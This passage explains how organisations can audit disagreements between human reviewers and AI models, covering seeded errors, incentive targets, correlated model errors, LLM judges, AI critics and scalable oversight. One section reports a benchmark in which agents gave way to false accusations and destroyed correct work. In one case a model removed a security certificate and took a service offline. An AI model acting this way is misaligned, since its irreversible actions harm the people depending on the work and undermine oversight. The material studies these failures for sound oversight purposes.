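The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort, and *q*′(*e*) is how much that effort raises the chance of catching an error. In the first line, *R* is the pay for a correct answer and *p* is the AI's error rate, so the reward for effort falls to zero as *p* does. In the second, *b* is the bonus and *ρ* is the share of cases with a seeded error. The employer chooses both. If 2 per cent of cases contain a seeded error, a bonus of just over £25 makes a 50p check worthwhile however rarely the AI fails. The employer pays the bonus on at most one case in 50, so it costs at most about 50p a case.

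The model omits conscience, professional pride and fear of being sued, which probably keep some real reviewers checking. Its reviewers also never raise a false alarm. A real reviewer paid only for catching errors could reject everything, so an employer would have to penalise unjustified overrides too. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated reviewers, so how people would respond is still unknown.

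One proposal is to test reviewers with seeded errors, made by altering the AI's answers or by reusing old AI mistakes that someone has corrected. Old mistakes are harder to recognise as tests because they are genuine, but an organisation may not have enough of them. A hospital also needs a reliable way to withdraw any seeded error that a reviewer accepts, before it can affect a patient.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people who aren't rewarded for checking an AI's advice tend to accept it, even where their own judgment would be better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better.

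### When employers reward agreement

An employer can also discourage disagreement directly. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. According to STAT, managers set staff a target to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's prediction, and narrowed it to 1 per cent in 2023. Staff who departed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal.

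UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage is based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The reply does not address whether a target influenced the people who make those decisions. A target can give employees good reason not to extend a stay, even when they have full authority to do so.

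One per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree. If they applied it to an average, staff could have made up for one long stay by shortening another, which would leave disagreements in the log but distort them.

A target like this also distorts the outcome an auditor would normally use to check the model. If staff end care on the predicted day, the actual length of stay matches the prediction, and the algorithm looks accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave. Readmissions and successful appeals would be better evidence. Families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that about 90 per cent of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The company says the case has no merit. Even if both numbers are right, the reversal rate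 is weak evidence about the denials nobody contested.

Employers who want honest disagreements should judge reviewers on cases with settled answers. Reviewers then benefit from correctly overriding the model, but not from copying its mistakes.

### Tennis umpires under machine review

People may also change their decisions when they know a machine can check them afterwards. In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where the ball landed. Officials still made the first call blind, without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If Hawk-Eye contradicted a challenged call, the stadium screen showed the result and the call was publicly reversed.

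*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both groups. Once players could challenge calls, the officials' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. It fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

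The likely reason is that wrongly calling a ball out causes more trouble than wrongly calling it in. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, the reversal settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Officials seem to have started avoiding wrong "out" calls. Within matches, they also became more likely to call close balls in after a public reversal of an "out" call.

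Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care because a machine could correct them. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The adjustments within matches make it more believable that review caused the shift, but don't prove it.

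Reviewers who don't see the model's output can still change their decisions because they know the two will be compared. If a hospital investigates missed bleeds but ignores false alarms, its radiologists may start to report more doubtful bleeds. The total number of disagreements might barely change, so an auditor should count missed bleeds and false alarms separately.

Player challenges also overturned only 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls and 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls near the line. A log of reversals would have left out most of these errors and overstated the share that were wrong "in" calls.

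### Models that give way

Disagreements can also disappear because the model changes its answer. A language model can do this when a reviewer objects, unlike a bleeding detector, which gives the same result whatever the radiologist thinks. If the language model switches to a reviewer's wrong answer, the final answers agree and the log may contain no disagreement.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested this with 365 tasks for AI agents. In each task, the agent completed or inherited correct work and was then falsely told that the work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence for the work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were somewhere the agent couldn't reach, such as another company's system. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The researchers measured harm by checking whether services that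 depended on the work still ran afterwards.

Across the 14 models, the share of runs in which a model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06 per cent (MiniMax M2.7). In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway and took the secure service offline. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

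The stronger models mostly caused damage after finding the evidence that supported the work, while the weaker ones more often accepted the blame and then acted on it. Harm was greatest when the pressure came from someone in authority, which matters for oversight because a reviewer usually has authority over the model.

Every accusation in the test was false, so a model that ignored all criticism would have had a perfect score. The test therefore measured how often models give way when they shouldn't, but not how well they tell good objections from bad ones. Mao and colleagues also tested two safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, which together had damaged work in 42 per cent of runs. Instructing the agent to require new evidence it could check before undoing verified work cut this to 13 per cent. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in cut it to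 11 per cent.

To preserve disagreements, the software should log the model's first answer before anyone replies to it, just as it should lock a reviewer's first answer before revealing the model's. If the model later changes its answer, the log should include what the reviewer said and whether it contained new evidence. A model that changes its answer when asked only "Are you sure?" provides no independent check on its reviewer, even if the two nearly always end up agreeing.

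### Routine acceptance under UK law

In the UK, a decision can count as solely automated if its human reviewer accepts everything, because data protection law applies that term to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament added this wording in 2025, and the same test applies to police and other law-enforcement bodies under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended. If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the people affected, let them contest it and offer them a human review. It also faces restrictions on using sensitive data, such as health records.

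The ICO, the UK regulator, had taken a similar view for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the regulator's position that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Both conditions matter, since a reviewer who routinely agrees with a very good model may still be doing the job properly.

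The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making published on 31 March, sets out what a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
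- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The draft also tells organisations to record how the human was involved. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a 2026 article with similar conditions for doctors who oversee AI. The article's conditions include time to assess the output, which the ICO's list does not mention. Even a trained reviewer with full authority would struggle to meet the other conditions with only three seconds per case.

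A companion report on recruitment shows how the ICO applies the test. It draws on work with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. Most employers believed their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice the employers were often making solely automated decisions. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on those the software rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

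A manager like this could have a healthy-looking override rate. Suppose the software rates 200 candidates green and 500 red, and the manager rejects 80 of the greens and all of the reds. The override rate is 80 in 700, or 11 per cent, yet 500 people may have had no meaningful review. An auditor should calculate the override rate separately for each recommendation, and check how long the manager spent on the red candidates and whether they opened the applications.

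The employer could also use seeded errors here, giving a few strong applications a red rating to see whether the manager overrides it, provided it corrects the ratings before any applicant is rejected because of them. Catching these errors would show that the manager can review red-rated candidates properly. But the draft guidance requires such a review for every rejected candidate, so the employer also needs evidence from each case.

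The draft sets no minimum override rate. An employer worried about the legal test might set one and tell managers to reverse, say, one recommendation in 20. Managers who agreed with the software would then have to invent disagreements, and the log would be no more reliable than one kept by staff told to agree.

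## When the model is more accurate than its reviewers

As a model improves, a growing share of its disagreements with reviewers are the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 yes-or-no cases and get 10 per cent of them wrong, independently of the model's errors.

| Model's error rate | Disagreements | Reviewer wrong | Model wrong | Share that are the reviewer's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
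| 10 per cent | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 50 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1,400 | 950 | 450 | 68 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1,080 | 990 | 90 | 92 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,008 | 999 | 9 | 99 per cent |

The number of disagreements stays above 1,000 however accurate the model becomes, because the reviewers keep making errors. An auditor looking for the model's mistakes would find one in every 2 disagreements when the model's error rate is 10 per cent, one in every 12 when it is 1 per cent, and one in every 112 when it is 0.1 per cent.

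Adjudicators' mistakes make the search harder still. Suppose they settle 5 per cent of disagreements wrongly. At a model error rate of 1 per cent, they would find about 86 of the 90 model errors but also blame the model for about 50 of the reviewers' mistakes. More than a third of the errors they attributed to the model would really be the reviewers'. If the model's error rate were 0.1 per cent, the proportion would be about 85 per cent.

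Shared errors would also hide some of the model's mistakes. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the model is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. If the reviewers made the same mistake in half of those 100, only 50 of the model's mistakes would appear in the log, among 1,000 disagreements.

### Human judgments as the standard for AI

Developers often test models against human judgments because they have no other answer key. Tested against the reviewers above, a perfect model would score only 90 per cent, while a model that copied all of the reviewers' mistakes would score 100. A model with a 5 per cent error rate would score 86 per cent and one with a 1 per cent error rate would score 89.2 per cent, so eliminating four-fifths of a model's errors would raise its score by only about three points.

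The same problem arises when a model's answers are used as the standard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark a correct answer to it as wrong. The judges also overrated weaker models that made the same mistakes as the judges.

Training on these errors can make a model worse. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the reviewers above corrected a model with a 1 per cent error rate every time they disagreed with it, 990 of their 1,080 corrections would be wrong. A model trained on those corrections would learn the consistent mistakes among them, as it would when trained on overrides.

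### Models that criticise other models

To make reviewers more accurate, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a language model that points out faults in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew of at least one real fault in each program. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and training rewarded critiques like the ones they preferred.

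CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into code than human contractors did. The contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. Contractors working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. If the critic reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with the critique available. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique described a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6 per cent of the time.

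The critic may have picked out worse answers, or its critiques may have persuaded people to mark down good ones. Having people re-rate the same flagged answers, half with the critique and half without, would help separate these effects. Still, the result suggests that some of the "flawless" ratings were reviewer errors that people would mostly have missed on a second unaided reading.

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and is now mainly of historical interest. By late 2025 OpenAI was using a successor to review every proposed change to its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reviewer can search a whole code base and run programs. Code authors made changes after 52.7 per cent of its comments. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

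Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed. They note that this test cannot show whether any new faults the reviewer reports are real without further human input. A stronger reviewer could therefore find faults that people had missed and get no credit for them.

The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes much of the code, and it found more of the known faults in human-written code than in Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that faults in the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty. A tendency for models to overlook their own mistakes would also produce this gap.

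*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger model's answers, both when the stronger model was answering and when it was training. The critic did not need to know the correct answer, because the stronger model could combine a useful objection with what it already knew. But the critiques must not be misleading, so the researchers recommend filtering them before training. The experiments are only indirect evidence about human critics, but they suggest asking reviewers who are less accurate than the model what looks wrong with an answer, as well as whether it is right.

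### Sending people the uncertain cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for cases in which people were still more accurate than a model. They had an AI rater and groups of people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

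If confidence was above 62 per cent, the AI's verdict stood. The other 280 sentences went to people, whose majority verdict replaced the AI's.

| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5 per cent | 87.7 per cent |
| People working alone | 71.3 per cent | 89.3 per cent |
| People with the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5 per cent | 91.3 per cent |

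The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gains might be slightly smaller on new ones. The method also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain ones, so more than half of its errors never reached a person.

In a later round, the raters had become more accurate with practice, and the quotations the AI gave as evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters working alone.

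*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, found a much smaller gain from combining human and model answers. It used questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 68.9 per cent of the test questions correctly, and the majority answer from a group of people was right on 49.9 per cent. Combining the two by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

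People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15.5 per cent. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two would have been right on only about 78 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which answer to choose. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

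The human participants were members of the public, and experts would probably have done better on the science questions. People did better than the AI on one of the three deception tasks (83.3 per cent against 81.7 per cent), but on 60 questions that is a difference of one answer.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Other studies find that people and models make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word could make an everyday reasoning question easier or harder for both. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models and found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong answers were fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts.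 The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4, but it suggests that a model can improve without its remaining errors becoming easier for people to notice.

Models also share many errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

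*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, the largest of three Qwen models judged 71 per cent of the smallest Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41).

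More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each matched the reference answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. Suppose 4 per cent of them are wrong, and three judges each make independent mistakes on about 4.3 per cent of cases. Each judge will appear to be wrong 8 per cent of the time. Because the judges usually contradict the same wrong references, the correlation between their apparent errors will be about 0.43, and any two judges will appear to err together six times as often as chance predicts. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in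 the reference answers made little difference for a group of ten weaker judges, but such errors matter more for accurate judges, which make fewer mistakes of their own.

Similar results appear in forecasting, where bad labels can't explain them because forecasts are checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The people and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

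### A second model as tie-breaker

An organisation that can't afford human adjudication may use a second model to settle disagreements between its reviewers and the first model. If the two models often make the same mistakes, the second will overrule reviewers who were right.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, when one of the three leading judges was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent error rate and a tie-breaker repeats 60 per cent of its mistakes. In the 90 disagreements where the reviewer is right, the tie-breaker would support the model 54 times, and the log would record the reviewer as wrong each time. An independent tie-breaker with the same accuracy as the model would make this mistake about once.

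A weaker model's errors may be more independent, but the model may still be inaccurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, but the smaller models were right only 66 per cent of the time. On the same log, one of them would agree with the reviewer in about 59 of the 90 disagreements where the reviewer was right and about 337 of the 990 where the reviewer was wrong. Its agreement would raise the chance that the reviewer was right from 8 per cent to about 15 per cent. That could help an auditor choose which cases to check first, but it would not be enough to settle them.

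Adding more models helps less than one might expect. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth if the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers differed from the majority view of 100 people. The people may sometimes be wrong on a task like this, but unanimity among models is still much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

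### Testing a model on its own disagreements

If a developer tests a model on cases selected because that same model disagreed with the labels, the selection distorts the result. Such cases are tempting as test questions because they are often hard and experts may already have settled them.

Suppose the labels are wrong in 10 per cent of 10,000 cases and model A is wrong in 5 per cent, with independent errors. Model A and the labels disagree on 1,400 cases, and experts settle all of them correctly. Model A was right in 950, so it scores 68 per cent on a test made from these cases. Model B, which is equally accurate but whose errors are independent of both model A's and the labels', scores 95 per cent. The test makes B look far better because it contains nearly all of A's mistakes but only a proportionate share of B's.

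The bias can also favour model A if the experts follow its answers or if the test counts unchecked agreements as correct, as discrepant analysis does.

The language-learning company Duolingo built a dataset in this way, with several safeguards. The task in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) is to judge from a short sentence whether the speaker is, for example, an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. Duolingo uses these labels to match lines to characters in its app. The researchers started with about 195,000 texts that had inconsistent labels and had a language model label part of the collection. They then sampled about two cases where the model disagreed with the original label for every one where it agreed.

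A trained annotator for each language relabelled the sample under clearer guidelines, before seeing any model's answer. A senior expert audited some of the labels at random, reviewed selected cases in which a model and the annotator still differed, and made the final decision. The researchers tested four models on the relabelled sample and warn that it is not "an unbiased sample of all production data".

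The safeguards protect the labels but don't remove the effect of the selection. With the same mix of two disagreements to one agreement, model A would score about 78 per cent and model B would still score 95. Testing several models only partly fixes this, because models that share errors with the selecting model will also score too low.

Gao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test cases affects a model's score. On the selected cases, the best model scored 43.9 at identifying sentences spoken by a child, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Scores rose above 70 on the larger set from which the researchers had drawn those cases. The true performance is uncertain because labels in the larger set that nobody had checked were left unchanged. A developer who wants to know how a model will perform in ordinary use should test it on a random sample, or weight the selected cases by how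 common each kind is.

### Overseeing a model stronger than its reviewers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using the proposed methods in production. OpenAI's code reviewer comes close, since it points out faults that people might not find alone. The question for disagreement logs is whether a reviewer's objection still helps to find errors once the model is usually right.

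One position is that disagreements remain useful as long as people can check the model's reasons or a later outcome. Checking a specific reason can be much easier than reaching the right answer alone. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) compared AI reviews of 48 research papers with the official human reviews. An audit of 200 objections that only the AI systems had raised suggested that many were legitimate. Scoring the AI reviews by their agreement with the human reviews would have counted those objections as mistakes. People could also check how much weight the AI systems gave each objection, which was often too much. Most of the systems treated 25 to 55 per cent of their objections to accepted papers as decisive, although the officials who accepted the papers had treated none as decisive.

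Later events can reveal errors that nobody could see at the time. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search for conversations in which ChatGPT users became more upset or frustrated. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the company's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for code to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and the mistake became apparent only when the code deleted everything. In another, a user had just felt a strong earthquake, but ChatGPT insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. The user could be right about this without being more accurate than the model about earthquakes in general. However, this method would miss harmful answers that left users content.

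In some fields, software can check the answer. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026) translated legal and financial rules into formal logic and used a proof checker to establish the answers to 1,379 questions. If a reviewer and a model disagree about one of these questions, the checked answer settles it without a third opinion. People still have to make sure that the formal rules mean the same as the original ones, and many judgments can't be translated this way.

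The opposing position is that disagreements lose their value where people can check neither the reasons nor the outcome. If a model recommends a research plan that will take ten years to test, and the reviewer cannot follow its argument, the reviewer's objection is weak evidence that the plan is wrong. A second expert may understand the argument no better, and a second model may make the same mistake as the first.

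The two positions predict different results when reviewers see a model's reasons and decide whether to change their answers.

| What to measure | If people can check the reasons or outcome | If they can check neither |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' accuracy after seeing the reasons | Rises when the model is right and does not fall when it is wrong | Rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong |
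| Disagreements in which reviewers keep their answer | Contain a higher share of model errors than those in which they give way | Contain about the same share |
| Independent adjudicators | Usually reach the same answer, and it is usually right | Split, or agree on answers that are often wrong |

Jain and colleagues' experiment supports both sets of predictions, using the same 280 sentences. Showing people only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy further when the AI was right but lowered it significantly when the AI was wrong. How an organisation presents a model's case can therefore determine whether reviewers check it or simply follow it. Xu and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Showing people the AI's two most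 likely answers, with explanations, improved their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but did not make them significantly better at catching its mistakes.

An organisation can run a similar test on old cases whose outcomes it now knows, using the model's past mistakes as seeded errors. If reviewers who saw the model's reasons rejected right and wrong answers equally often, their disagreements with it on similar cases would not help identify its errors. The organisation cannot test cases whose outcomes never become known, so it would have to assume that reviewers do as well on those as on the ones it could test, an assumption that is weakest for the hardest cases.

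A more capable model does not settle disagreements about what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences.
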